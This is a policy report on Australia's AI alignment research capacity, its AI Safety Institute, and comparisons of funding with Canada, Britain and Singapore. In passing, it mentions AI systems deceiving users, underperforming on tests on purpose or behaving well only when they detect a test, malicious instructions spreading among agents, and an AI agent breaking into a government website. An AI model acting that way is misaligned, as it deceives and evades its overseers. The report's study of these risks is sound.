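Ethicists have good reasons to reject the charge that they crowded out more important work. The harms they studied were real, and the government was causing some of them. Robodebt applied a bad calculation, without advanced AI, to a great many people who had little power to contest it. In 2019, research on contestable decisions could help such people soon, while research on controlling systems that didn't yet exist might never help anyone. Some critics went further and accused AI companies of talking about extinction to distract the public. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the warnings to shouting about a monster while the companies took people's data and spread bias. Her criticism fits some executives better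 than Dazeley or Hutter, who were studying these problems in universities years earlier.

AI ethics has also brought people into AI safety. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University (ACU), began researching the ethics of AI after trying ChatGPT. He then took a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and was one of two Australians to sign the extinction statement, according to ACU. Seth Lazar, who led Humanising Machine Intelligence, later organised a workshop on severe risks from advanced AI. Governments were already used to consulting ethicists, and some of those ethicists made it easier for them to take catastrophic risk seriously.

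Some ethical work is part of alignment. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its surgical waiting list. A badly aligned system might delete patients from the list, and preventing that is a technical problem. But even if the system were perfectly obedient, someone would have to decide whether it should put the sickest patients first or those who had waited longest. A philosopher can help decide what the system should aim for, but an engineer still has to work out how to make a neural network aim for it. Australia has more people able to do the philosophical part than the engineering, so counting ethicists' work as part of alignment is fair but doesn't make up for the shortage of technical work.

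The strongest objection to the displacement claim is that alignment competes mainly with other subjects in computer science. A law school that gives up its specialist in algorithmic accountability will hire another lawyer. The people who could run interpretability experiments mostly work in computing and mathematics departments, where they compete for posts with specialists in robotics, computer vision and medical imaging. Between 2010 and 2023, the ARC spent about seven times as much under AI codes as the ADM+S grant was worth. If alignment lost good researchers to another subject, it probably lost far more to applied machine learning than to ethics.

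### The dispute over the Australian AISI

Since 2026 the argument has also been about what the Australian AISI should study, because the institute is too small to study everything. Some experts want it to concentrate on frontier models and what they may be able to do in future, ABC News reported. Others want it to work on current harms such as discrimination, privacy breaches, scams and unsafe products.

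Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales and a reviewer of the 2019 discussion paper, didn't take either side when the ABC interviewed him. He said the institute would have to choose its focus carefully, and that the challenge was to give "meaningful support and advice" with its level of funding. His own campaigning has been about holding companies to account. Earlier in 2026 he warned that a lack of rules could leave young people "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". In October he argued that a parliamentary committee should have asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions. The committee's deputy chair argued with him over this and asked why he hadn't supplied the questions himself (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

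Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, puts more weight on present harms. One heading in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) is "The harms are already here," and her examples include voice cloning, scams and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. As next steps, she recommends a legal duty of care for online services and help for people who lack digital access. She also takes alignment seriously, citing experiments in which AI systems deceived users or deliberately did badly on tests. She wants more money for the institute and a wider public debate about AI.

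Kate Conroy, who runs the institute, told the July forum that it would take on both frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to those that affect the most marginalised and vulnerable people, Weatherall reports. Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy and helped write the 2024 framework for AI in government. Her appointment was a little surprising, since the job advertisement, *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, listed computer science, mathematics, law and several other fields but not philosophy, though it allowed for "other relevant disciplines". CW, the journalist who broke the news, wrote in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that choosing her over someone with "real technical expertise" signalled what the government wanted.

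The message isn't obvious, though. Much of Conroy's earlier work was about how far armed forces should hand decisions to machines. When the Royal Australian Air Force put an AI system on one of its patrol aircraft, she described it as "a helper, not a decider". Keeping people in charge of capable systems is also a central concern of alignment research, even if she comes to it from ethics. Under her, the institute is also supporting CSIRO's alignment project. The institute's frontier work will depend less on her own training than on whether she can hire people who can examine the newest models, and few Australian university groups train such people.

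## What Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore did differently

Australia produced 69.9 AI publications per million people in 2024, compared with 70.7 in Canada and 71.8 in the United Kingdom, according to OECD data in the Australian Academy of Science's paper. All three countries were below 25 in 2000 and have risen at a similar pace. Australia does about as much AI research for its size as the other two, so a general shortage of AI research can't explain why so little of Australia's is on alignment.

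Comparing dedicated groups would require the same university-by-university search in each country. Public funding and named researchers are easier to trace, and they show that Canada and Britain pay academics specifically to work on alignment, which Australia has barely begun to do.

### What each country set aside

All four governments now fund an AI safety institute. Weatherall gives rounded budgets for the institutes in Australian dollars, and the table shows these per year and per person.

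| Country | Institute's budget | Per year | Per person per year | AI publications per million people, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.4m over four years | $7m | $0.26 | 69.9 |
| Canada | About $50m over five years | $10m | $0.24 | 70.7 |
| United Kingdom | About $460m in the 2025 spending review | $115m to $153m | $1.70 to $2.20 | 71.8 |
| Singapore | About $11m a year | $11m | $1.80 | Over 250 |

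The British figure is a range because the spending review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four. Britain spends at least six times as much per person as Australia. But Canada spends slightly less than Australia, so the size of the institute's budget can't explain the difference between those two countries. How each institute spends its money matters more, because a government can spend the whole budget on its own staff and fund no professors.

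Britain both hires its own researchers and funds academics. Its AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 with awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for researchers in any country, and an earlier scheme that supported 20 projects on how AI could disrupt society. At least one Australian university has benefited. The institute names Queensland University of Technology as a partner in a project on AI models that work out where a photograph was taken, though this is privacy research rather than alignment.

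Canada's safety institute funds academics through CIFAR, a research charity that the federal and provincial governments support. CIFAR already ran the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the federal government created in 2017 to attract AI researchers to Canadian universities and keep them there. The chairs provide several years of research money and aren't reserved for alignment. When the institute wanted university research, it could turn to an organisation that knew most of the country's leading AI academics and was already funding many of them.

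Singapore put its AI safety institute inside Nanyang Technological University, which should make it easier for academics to take part. It is hard to say how much alignment research has resulted. The institute works largely on testing AI systems and assuring users that they are safe, and a country can do both well without a professor who studies why a model would pursue the wrong goal. Singapore is better evidence that a small country far from London and San Francisco can do a great deal of AI research.

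Australia's AI Safety Institute has no comparable way of funding university research. Its *About us* page describes in-house specialists, work with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, joint testing with other countries and sponsorship of the AI Safety Forum, but doesn't mention a grant programme that academics could apply to.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest thing to a common test for academics in all these countries. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that Canada's institute was a founding partner. Australia joined seven months later.

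The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists a six-week application period, from 30 July to 10 September, with first-stage results due a week later. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how far others could act on the results, and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

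That is a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent, less than half the ARC's. But every applicant was proposing alignment research, so they did not compete with other fields or have to persuade a specialist in another area, such as databases, that the problem existed. Of the shortlisted applicants, 59 per cent received an award. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, or about £450,000 (roughly A$900,000) per project, more than the average Discovery Project receives.

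Many of the winners are known for work in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and they will apply that theory to AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make training more predictable. Current methods usually find parameters that work well, but many different sets of parameters do, and developers can't tell in advance which set they will get. Silverstein's method should reach each set with a known probability, which might let developers steer training away from the misaligned ones. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford MS&E, describes another project, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

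One award can pay for a small group, at least temporarily. Three researchers in Tübingen won two years' funding from the UK government for five full-time staff, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). They will study whether models can detect when they are being tested, since a model that can might behave well only during the test. The Australian group costed earlier also has five members, not counting its leader.

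It is unconfirmed whether any of the 60 awards went to an Australian university. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which doesn't name them all. Even if no Australian university won, that would prove little, because Australia's share of the world's AI publications suggests it would receive only about one award. The number of Australian applications would be more informative, but the institute's announcement doesn't break down the 800 applications by country. Many Australian mathematicians may have heard about alignment too late to apply. The Sydney programme that introduced some of them to the subject began in November 2025, two months after the deadline.

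It is also unclear how much Australia contributed, because the UK government reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million but doesn't say how much the Australian AISI gave. The Australian AISI was named as a backer in the same announcement as the first awards, so its support came too late to encourage anyone in Australia to apply.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second funding round would open that summer. According to the fund's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Because the competition may not run again, academics can't build a group around it.

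### How Canada used the fund

Canada used the Alignment Project to pay its own researchers. CIFAR committed C$1 million and chose four projects at Canadian universities (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each project gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, plus computing resources and expert support. A similar sum in Australian dollars would employ one postdoc and one doctoral student at ARC rates. CIFAR's whole commitment is less than ANU spent each year on Humanising Machine Intelligence.

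Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, has one of the four grants. She wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. To be 95 per cent sure that a model gives a dangerous answer no more than once in a million prompts, a tester has to run about three million prompts without a failure, because (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about three million. Even at that rate, a model that receives 100 million prompts a day would give about 100 dangerous answers a day. Engineers and insurers have statistical tools for estimating the probability of rare events from much less data, and Jiang's project will adapt them to language models.

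Her colleague Linglong Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave after release. In Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents, and Yonatan Kahn is building training data from simulated particle physics. Unlike with ordinary text, the researchers know exactly what process generated this data, so they can check whether a model has learned that process or only reproduces its results.

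All of the four except Kahn hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Amii, the Alberta institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, has a director of AI trust and safety (Amii, 2026). The grants are too short to sustain a dedicated group, but these academics already had jobs, colleagues and other research money, so a year's funding may be enough to get them started on alignment. It would do much less for a young Australian researcher with no job to return to afterwards.

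The Canadian programme suggests that a strong interest in AI ethics is not enough to keep alignment out. The four awards brought it to 16 projects, not all of them technical. In November 2025 CIFAR announced research networks on faked evidence in courts and on linguistic inequality. Five weeks after the alignment grants, it awarded another sum of over C$1 million for the social side of AI safety. Catherine Régis, a law professor, co-directs the programme with the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot. The difference from Australia is that Canada set aside money for both ethics and alignment.

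### Famous advocates, DeepMind and distance

Canada may simply have been lucky in its professors. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montréal helped invent modern AI, and both later became prominent in warning about it. When people like that say AI could escape human control, a minister can hardly dismiss the idea as science fiction. Bengio also founded LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that won an Alignment Project grant to build an AI system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. (He is on the fund's advisory board, too, which makes LawZero's award weaker evidence of how Canadian proposals fare with strangers.)

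There is much truth in this explanation, but it is incomplete. Two of CIFAR's four grants went to Alberta, whose best-known AI researcher, Richard Sutton, has argued that people shouldn't fear being succeeded by machines. Funding also contributed to Canada's luck. CIFAR began supporting Hinton's programme on neural networks in 2004, when most computer scientists thought they were a dead end. Australia had some luck too, with Hutter and his students in Canberra, but it had no organisation to keep the subject going after they left.

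Britain's advantage could come from DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The company employs many alignment researchers, and some move into government, such as Geoffrey Irving, who became a research director at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also has a new research agreement with DeepMind. No Australian institute could recruit from a comparable company nearby. But DeepMind can also hire researchers away from universities, as happened at ANU, so its presence explains the strength of the British institute better than that of British university groups. A country also doesn't need such a company to have alignment researchers, since Canada has them and is not home to a comparable one.

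London loses researchers too. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving the institute for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he will start an alignment research non-profit. Daniel Murfet, formerly of Melbourne, is one of his co-founders.

Population accounts for part of the gap. Canada has about one and a half times as many people as Australia, and Britain about two and a half times as many. If Australia had one group, we should expect one or two in Canada and two or three in Britain from population alone. The number of individual researchers also needs to be adjusted for population. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, gave US$15.7 million to alignment projects on deep learning, and its recipients included Roger Grosse in Toronto and Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University in Montréal. Adding CIFAR's four makes six Canadian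 professors, hardly more than Australia's five. But the Canadian count comes from only two funding announcements, while the Australian count comes from a search across ten universities and includes people who only partly qualify. A similar search in Canada would surely find more.

Distance is a more plausible explanation, because alignment is a small field and much of it happens in and around San Francisco and London. A student in Toronto can fly to San Francisco for a workshop in under six hours. From Sydney the flight takes more than 13, and a video call with London has to take place in the evening for one side. Distance can't have hurt Australian AI research much in general, since Australia publishes as much of it per head as Canada. But researchers in a large field can learn what matters from journals and colleagues, while an Australian in alignment may have no colleagues nearby who work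 on it, so missing the conversations overseas does more harm.

Venture capitalists also invested US$18.5 billion in Canadian AI between 2012 and 2024, compared with US$5.6 billion in Australian AI, according to the Academy. Canada received more than twice as much per person. This money probably helps Canada keep its engineers, but very little venture capital goes to alignment research at universities.

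### What a few countries can establish

Unlike Australia, Canada and Britain have grants reserved for alignment and well-known scientists who take loss of control seriously. They also have larger populations and shorter journeys to the main laboratories. There are too few countries here to separate the effects of these differences statistically. The choice of countries also favours those that succeeded. A fair sample would include places that publish plenty of AI research but little on alignment, and are closer to California than Sydney is.

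Open Philanthropy was paying professors in Toronto and Montréal for alignment research before Britain's institute was founded in 2023 or Canada's in 2024. So the public money partly followed researchers who were already there, and who may have persuaded their governments to spend it.

The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations than for showing that Australia would get the same results by copying CIFAR. Australia has signed memoranda on AI safety with both governments, including the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), but cooperation between institutes doesn't by itself create university posts.

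The Alignment Project could provide much better evidence about the effect of funding. Its reviewers turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and the best of those were probably almost as good as the weakest of the 60 winners. If the institute checked in 2029 which of these researchers were still working on alignment, it could compare those who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out. If most of the winners had stayed in the field and most of those who narrowly missed out had returned to economics or physics, that would be strong evidence that earmarked grants help keep researchers in alignment. If those who missed out had kept working on alignment anyway, the money would matter less than whatever first made them apply.

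## Proposals to build capacity in Australia, and their first results

The federal government's main investment in AI safety so far is the Australian AI Safety Institute (the Australian AISI), which is part of the public service. There are also proposals for university posts, a research centre, more computing time and training programmes. The table gives rough costs, based mostly on the ARC rates and awards described earlier.

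| Proposal | Rough cost | Obstacle it addresses | What universities would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair in technical alignment, with two postdocs and three students | $553,000 a year | No posts in the subject | A group, if the money lasts |
| A Centre of Excellence for AI safety | $35 million over up to seven years | Short, scattered grants | Posts and scholarships at several universities |
| More research computing | $1 million a year for about 20 large fine-tuning studies | Too few chips for the biggest open-weight models | Computing time |
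| A larger government institute | Up to $100 million a year | Weak public testing, few technical jobs | Nothing directly |
| Short training programmes | Small, when they pay no stipends | Few ways into the field | Possible doctoral students |

### Posts, centres and computing

Australians for AI Safety asked for university research money in their 2023 campaign. A permanent chair would be a good use of it, because if the holder left, the university would normally advertise for another alignment researcher. ANU and Melbourne had no such position to fill. Three chairs, each with a small group, would cost about $1.7 million a year, less than a quarter of the Australian AISI's average budget. Filling the chairs would be harder than paying for them, and some of the new professors would probably have to come from overseas.

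A Centre of Excellence would last longer than most grants, but Australia has too few alignment researchers to lead one. A bid covering all of AI safety could have enough lead researchers if it included people who work on security, testing and the social effects of AI, though alignment might then get only a small share of the money.

Another model is the Cooperative Research Centre, in which universities work with companies or government agencies that share the cost. Kate Conroy, who now runs the Australian AISI, was chief scientist of one such centre, for defence. She co-wrote technical reports there and created toolkits for the ethical use of AI in the armed forces, according to ABC News. Partners usually want research they can use, so a centre would suit work on testing methods better than proofs about AIXI.

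Weatherall reports that the Tech Policy Design Institute, like the Australian Academy of Science, says Australia needs to secure computing power for research. This would mainly help alignment groups that want to fine-tune the largest open-weight models.

### How the government set up its institute

In August 2024 Senator David Pocock complained that the industry minister, Ed Husic, kept creating temporary expert bodies and had done nothing about a lasting institute. When Pocock heard what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he said "That seems very doable to me", according to Medianet (2024). The government did not announce an institute for another 15 months. It also spent 15 months and $200,000 convening a separate body of AI experts, then scrapped it in February 2026, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*.

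The ministers responsible, Ayres and Charlton (2025), promised in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. But the institute, a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has no statutory powers and is not an enforcement body, according to a ministerial brief from February 2026. The department released the brief under freedom of information law as part of *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025).

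Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that the institute has $29.9 million over four years, including $3.5 million for 2025–26. That leaves an average of $8.8 million a year for the next three years. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the total as $29.8 million, followed by $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. This ongoing funding is a big advantage, since no Australian alignment group is known to have anything like it.

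The institute tests and analyses new AI models, helps regulators and other agencies respond to risks, and tries to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. The February brief describes four teams. An alignment researcher would fit best in the technical evaluation team, which tests advanced systems and does safety research. The other teams track emerging risks, advise agencies and deal with regulators.

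Conroy, a philosopher, started in May 2026. In July Paul Salmon joined her as the institute's research lead for safety science. The University of Queensland's announcement of a talk by Salmon, *These aren’t the droids you’re looking for*, describes him as a professor of human factors (the study of how people work with machines and with each other) at the University of the Sunshine Coast. In the talk he used cases from road transport and defence to look for ways to control AI risks across the whole system of people, organisations and technology. According to Charlton, the team also includes people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, so it has some experience with frontier models even though neither of its named leaders comes from machine learning.

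### Who can work there

The first round of job advertisements, most of which closed in January 2026, offered research scientists between $122,000 and $173,000 a year. Candidates could work from anywhere in Australia. The department wanted at least three years of empirical research, including experience evaluating frontier AI systems, and five years for senior posts. If staff cost 30 per cent more than their salaries, the institute's average budget would pay for about 40 to 55 people at these rates, with nothing left for computing or travel. Four equal teams would have 10 to 14 people each.

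Applicants also had to be Australian citizens, as is normal in the federal public service. This rule excludes many of the researchers Australian universities have attracted. The institute could not have hired Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike or Tom Everitt unless they had first become citizens. An international student who finishes a doctorate on alignment in Melbourne can apply for a university job but not for one at the institute.

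There is a reasonable case for the rule, because some staff deal with intelligence agencies. It is harder to see why someone who studies the internal workings of an open-weight model needs to be a citizen. The institute could work with non-citizens who do this research by paying universities to employ them.

### The April deadline

In November 2025 the department told ministers that in-house testing of frontier AI would be running by 30 April 2026. The department probably missed that date. In late May a spokesperson said only that the institute would be "operational soon", and ABC News described Conroy as the institute's first confirmed member. In early June the industry minister, Tim Ayres, told a Senate committee that the institute was still recruiting.

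Charlton said that by July the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners, and that it had begun doing so in its first month of operations. The department had planned for the institute to do this testing by itself, but he did not say how much of it the institute could do alone. A delay of a month or two is not unusual for a new government body. It would be more worrying if the institute still depended on its partners to run the tests a year from now.

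### Alignment and networks of agents

The institute's alignment project with CSIRO, which also has help from British partners, is about how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. For example, nobody can carefully check a hundred thousand lines of AI-written code a day. One approach is to have a second AI system look for faults and explain them to a programmer, but this only works if the second system is reliable. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

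This project fits the definition of technical alignment research used here, and the Australian government is supporting it directly. But CSIRO is not a university, so the project doesn't by itself create academic jobs or PhD places.

In its other research project, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute to study how malicious instructions, deceptive information and mistakes might spread when many AI agents interact. Suppose every agent that acts on a bad instruction passes it to three others, each of which has a 30 per cent chance of acting on it too. Each affected agent then affects 0.9 more on average, and the problem dies out. If the chance rises to 40 per cent, the average is 1.2 and the problem can spread through the whole network. Someone testing the agents one at a time would see only a modest change. The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers and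 policymakers understand such risks.

On 25 May, Australia and Britain signed an agreement for their two institutes to share research findings, information about frontier models and good practice in testing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* adds that they plan joint research on new ways to measure and manage risks. The institutes will also be able to exchange staff temporarily. An exchange could give Australians practice in testing models before release, which is very hard to get at home, but the agreement covers the institutes' staff rather than academics.

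### What universities gain and lose

Universities have received little from the Australian AISI so far. It has announced no grants, chairs or scholarships for them, and the main partners in both of its research projects are outside the university system. Some academics are involved in its work. The institute says Australian researchers have contributed to joint testing exercises with other countries, including tests of whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. Academics could also apply to the Alignment Project, which the institute backs, if the project runs again.

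The institute could also take people away from universities. A postdoc on the ARC's rate earns about $97,600, and even the institute's lowest salary for a research scientist would be a quarter more. But Australian universities have very few alignment postdocs to lose, and the one academic publicly named as a recruit, Salmon, works in a different field. Charlton did not say whether Salmon would give up his chair. Conroy holds adjunct positions at two Queensland universities, according to ASPI's *S. Kate Conroy*. Adjunct positions are usually unpaid, so they wouldn't fund a group, though they could make it easier for her to work with academics.

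The institute may help universities more by hiring their graduates. Unlike Hutter's students, an Australian citizen who starts an alignment thesis today has at least one possible employer in the country. But this would increase the number of alignment groups only if a university also employed someone to supervise the thesis.

The institute could show whether it was taking researchers from universities by publishing where its technical staff had worked before. It would be adding to the country's expertise if most came from overseas or from industry, but mainly moving existing expertise between employers if most came from the few Australian groups that do related work.

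### A survey of possible recruits

In late 2025, before the institute began hiring, Good Ancestors, the charity that organised the 2023 open letter, surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. It asked what attracted them to the institute, what would put them off working there and what its mission should be. The results appeared in January 2026.

The most popular attraction was the chance to build strong international connections, which 67.9 per cent of respondents said would help draw them, or others like them, to a job at the institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker. More than half said the same of a budget below $10 million a year, and the institute's average annual funding is below that level.

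Most respondents (58.2 per cent) wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Another 30.6 per cent preferred catastrophic risks alone, and 11.2 per cent preferred the broader harms. These percentages are consistent with 134 answers but not with 139, so a few respondents probably skipped the question.

Cyber Daily does not say how Good Ancestors found its respondents. If it used its own contacts and mailing lists, people who already cared about catastrophic risk would have been more likely to hear about the survey and answer it. Suppose 1,000 Australians had the right expertise and 300 of them were interested in working at the institute. If 28 per cent of the interested people answered, but only 7 per cent of everyone else, interested people would make up 30 per cent of the group but 63 per cent of the replies. A larger sample would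 not fix this if Good Ancestors recruited it in the same way.

The survey therefore can't show what share of Australian experts would work for the institute. It is better evidence that the budget could hinder recruitment, because about 70 or more respondents said that a budget like the present one would keep them away. But someone who called $10 million a minimum in the questionnaire might still accept a good job at a body that has $8.8 million, and the institute has hired experienced people. Its records of who applied, who turned down an offer and why would be more informative.

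Judging by the number of respondents, Australia has well over a hundred people with some professional expertise in AI safety or policy, compared with five named academics in technical alignment. Some of the others may be able to do technical research, but many will be lawyers, policy advisers or public servants.

### The call for $100 million a year

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued in April 2026 for a much bigger AI Safety Institute. Her article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, proposes spending up to $100 million a year, about 0.01 per cent of a $735 billion federal budget.

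Much of her case is economic. Companies that test AI systems and check their legal compliance tend to set up where there is credible public oversight, so a strong institute could attract an industry. It could also stop governments from overregulating the technology out of ignorance. She adds that AI companies give Britain's institute early access to new models because it is well funded and expert. It got to test Anthropic's Mythos model, but Australia's institute did not. She thinks Australia has to act soon because these relationships form early.

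Participants at the AI Safety Forum in July 2026 strongly supported a significantly higher budget for the Australian institute, Weatherall reports, though people who attend a conference on AI safety are not a neutral audience. When Pocock questioned him in June, Ayres defended the current budget as a "substantial investment" and said that the institute would grow stronger over time. In October, Britain promised its own institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about eight times the Australian institute's four-year budget.

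The main difficulty with Chaney's proposal is finding the staff. At the British institute's ratio of technical staff to budget, $100 million would pay for at least 65 to 90 technical staff, all of whom would have to be Australian citizens under the current rule. Some might return from San Francisco or London, but others would come from Australian universities, which would then have fewer people to train new researchers.

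Setting aside part of the money for universities would reduce this problem. Five per cent of it, or $5 million a year, could pay for nine small alignment groups, including their leaders. Chaney's article doesn't propose this. Her plan would make the government much better at testing AI systems, and might persuade more students to enter the field, but on its own it would not give a university a reason to hire an alignment professor.

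On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a separate AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Under the plan, companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, according to Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). The Australian AISI will give the regulator technical expertise, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026).

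This means more work for the institute's technical staff. Universities could also get some paid work from the evaluations, if the law lets academics carry them out. As Mayger describes it, the announcement included no money for university research. No Australian university appears to have announced a new AI safety centre since August.

### Forums and fellowships

One of the cheaper efforts, the Australian AI Safety Forum, has run twice, first in Sydney in November 2024 and then at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 July 2026. The Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026* describes the second forum as a way to bring researchers, officials and companies together, and says that participants didn't need a technical background. A ticket cost $595, nearly a week's income for a doctoral student on an ARC stipend. A mathematician might meet a future collaborator there, but nobody has published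 a count of the projects or jobs that came out of either forum.

The 2026 round of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship had seven weeks of meetings in January and February, followed by three weeks of support while fellows finished their projects. Fellows met every Saturday, with an optional second day during the week. The programme offered mentors, computing resources and a place to work, but no stipend or accommodation, so taking part was easier for people who lived in Sydney or had savings. It was open to technical researchers, entrepreneurs and people interested in policy.

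Fellows were expected to spend five to ten hours a week on a project. Over the seven weeks, that is 35 to 70 hours, or one to two weeks of full-time work. This may be enough time for fellows to discover whether they enjoy alignment research and to produce something to show a supervisor, but it is too little to learn to lead a research group.

The first in-person round had five fellows, three of whom now work in AI safety. A fourth co-founded an organisation concerned with existential risk but has since moved on. The organisers thought the online round that followed was much less effective, though several of its participants now work in the field.

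Three out of five is encouraging, but with so few people the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The organisers also warn that these outcomes don't measure the programme's effect, because they select people who are strongly motivated to work on AI safety, some of whom would have found jobs in it anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to estimate that effect, but with five fellows a year it would take many rounds to learn much. The 2026 fellows finished too recently for anyone to know whether they will stay in the field.

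Short courses like this one and the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a part-time programme that teaches technical skills, can prepare people to apply for a doctorate. But graduates who want to write a thesis on alignment have only a handful of possible supervisors in Australia. Unless universities hire more supervisors, a successful training programme could lead more people to go overseas.

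## Should Australian alignment researchers stay or go abroad?

A training programme can be worthwhile even if it mostly prepares Australians for jobs overseas. If someone in Berkeley finds a reliable way to catch an AI system deceiving its users, the method will work in Brisbane too. Whether a researcher should leave depends partly on whether the aim is to benefit the world, Australia or the researcher. People who disagree about it often have different aims in mind.

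### The case for going

The usual advice to beginners is to learn from people who already do the work well. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, says the best way to learn experimental research is to work somewhere that combines high-quality engineering with cutting-edge science, and suggests Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warns that how much doctoral students learn depends on their supervisor, who is hard to judge in advance. Someone who wants an alignment supervisor in Australia has about five people to choose from. By comparison, MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, has supported 446 researchers through its fellowships, according to its co-leader Kidd.

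This advice suits a 23-year-old with no ties better than an engineer with a mortgage and two children. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* explains that the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches part-time over 14 weeks because many skilled people can't leave their jobs or families for months. A less famous supervisor is also sometimes the better choice. 80,000 Hours recommends finding someone who supervises well and has time, and a professor in Ballarat may have more time than a team leader in San Francisco.

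Researchers abroad also have more colleagues working on the same problem. Resolution, the non-profit that Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet are helping to start, will have a large office in Berkeley and is aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders argue that science moves fastest when very good researchers share a building and talk regularly. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Researchers who work on human oversight might be able to work that out. If the two groups work in separate organisations and share ideas every six months, they will have only about six exchanges in three years.

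Studies of other sciences give mixed support for moving. In *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) tried to separate the effect of living in the United States from the fact that the country attracts good scientists. They used a visa rule that makes some foreign students leave after their doctorates. An early version of the study (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2008) matched 223 students on Fulbright scholarships, most of whom had to leave, with 223 foreign classmates who could stay. The Fulbright scholars spent 78 per cent of their later years outside the United States, compared with 33 per cent for their classmates. Those in poor countries published much less than they would have in America, but those in rich countries published as much.

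There were exceptions even in rich countries, where the scientists abroad collaborated less with Americans and were less often the last author on a paper, a position that in many sciences goes to the head of the laboratory. All of them also had American doctorates, so they already had the training that an Australian alignment student would go abroad to get. Unlike a chemist, an alignment researcher who moves to Sydney may find nobody else there in their field.

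In *Scientific Mobility and Knowledge Networks in High Emigration Countries*, Gibson and McKenzie (2013) traced top school students from New Zealand, Tonga and Papua New Guinea, which are more like Australia in their distance from the main centres. The students included members of New Zealand's mathematics and chemistry Olympiad teams. Among those who had become researchers, the ones living abroad produced substantially more research than equally able people who had stayed or come back. Because Gibson and McKenzie chose the sample by school results, they could compare people who looked similar before anyone left. But equally good students can differ in how much they want a research career, and the keener ones are probably more likely to emigrate.

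Moving to the United States doesn't guarantee access to the newest models, because the June 2026 order also applied to Australians on work visas in San Francisco. Employees of an AI laboratory normally get access to its models before any customer does, and they may be able to influence how the company trains them. Irving had an early role at OpenAI and DeepMind in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is now a standard way of training commercial models. Few employees will have that much influence, and 80,000 Hours cautions that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm.

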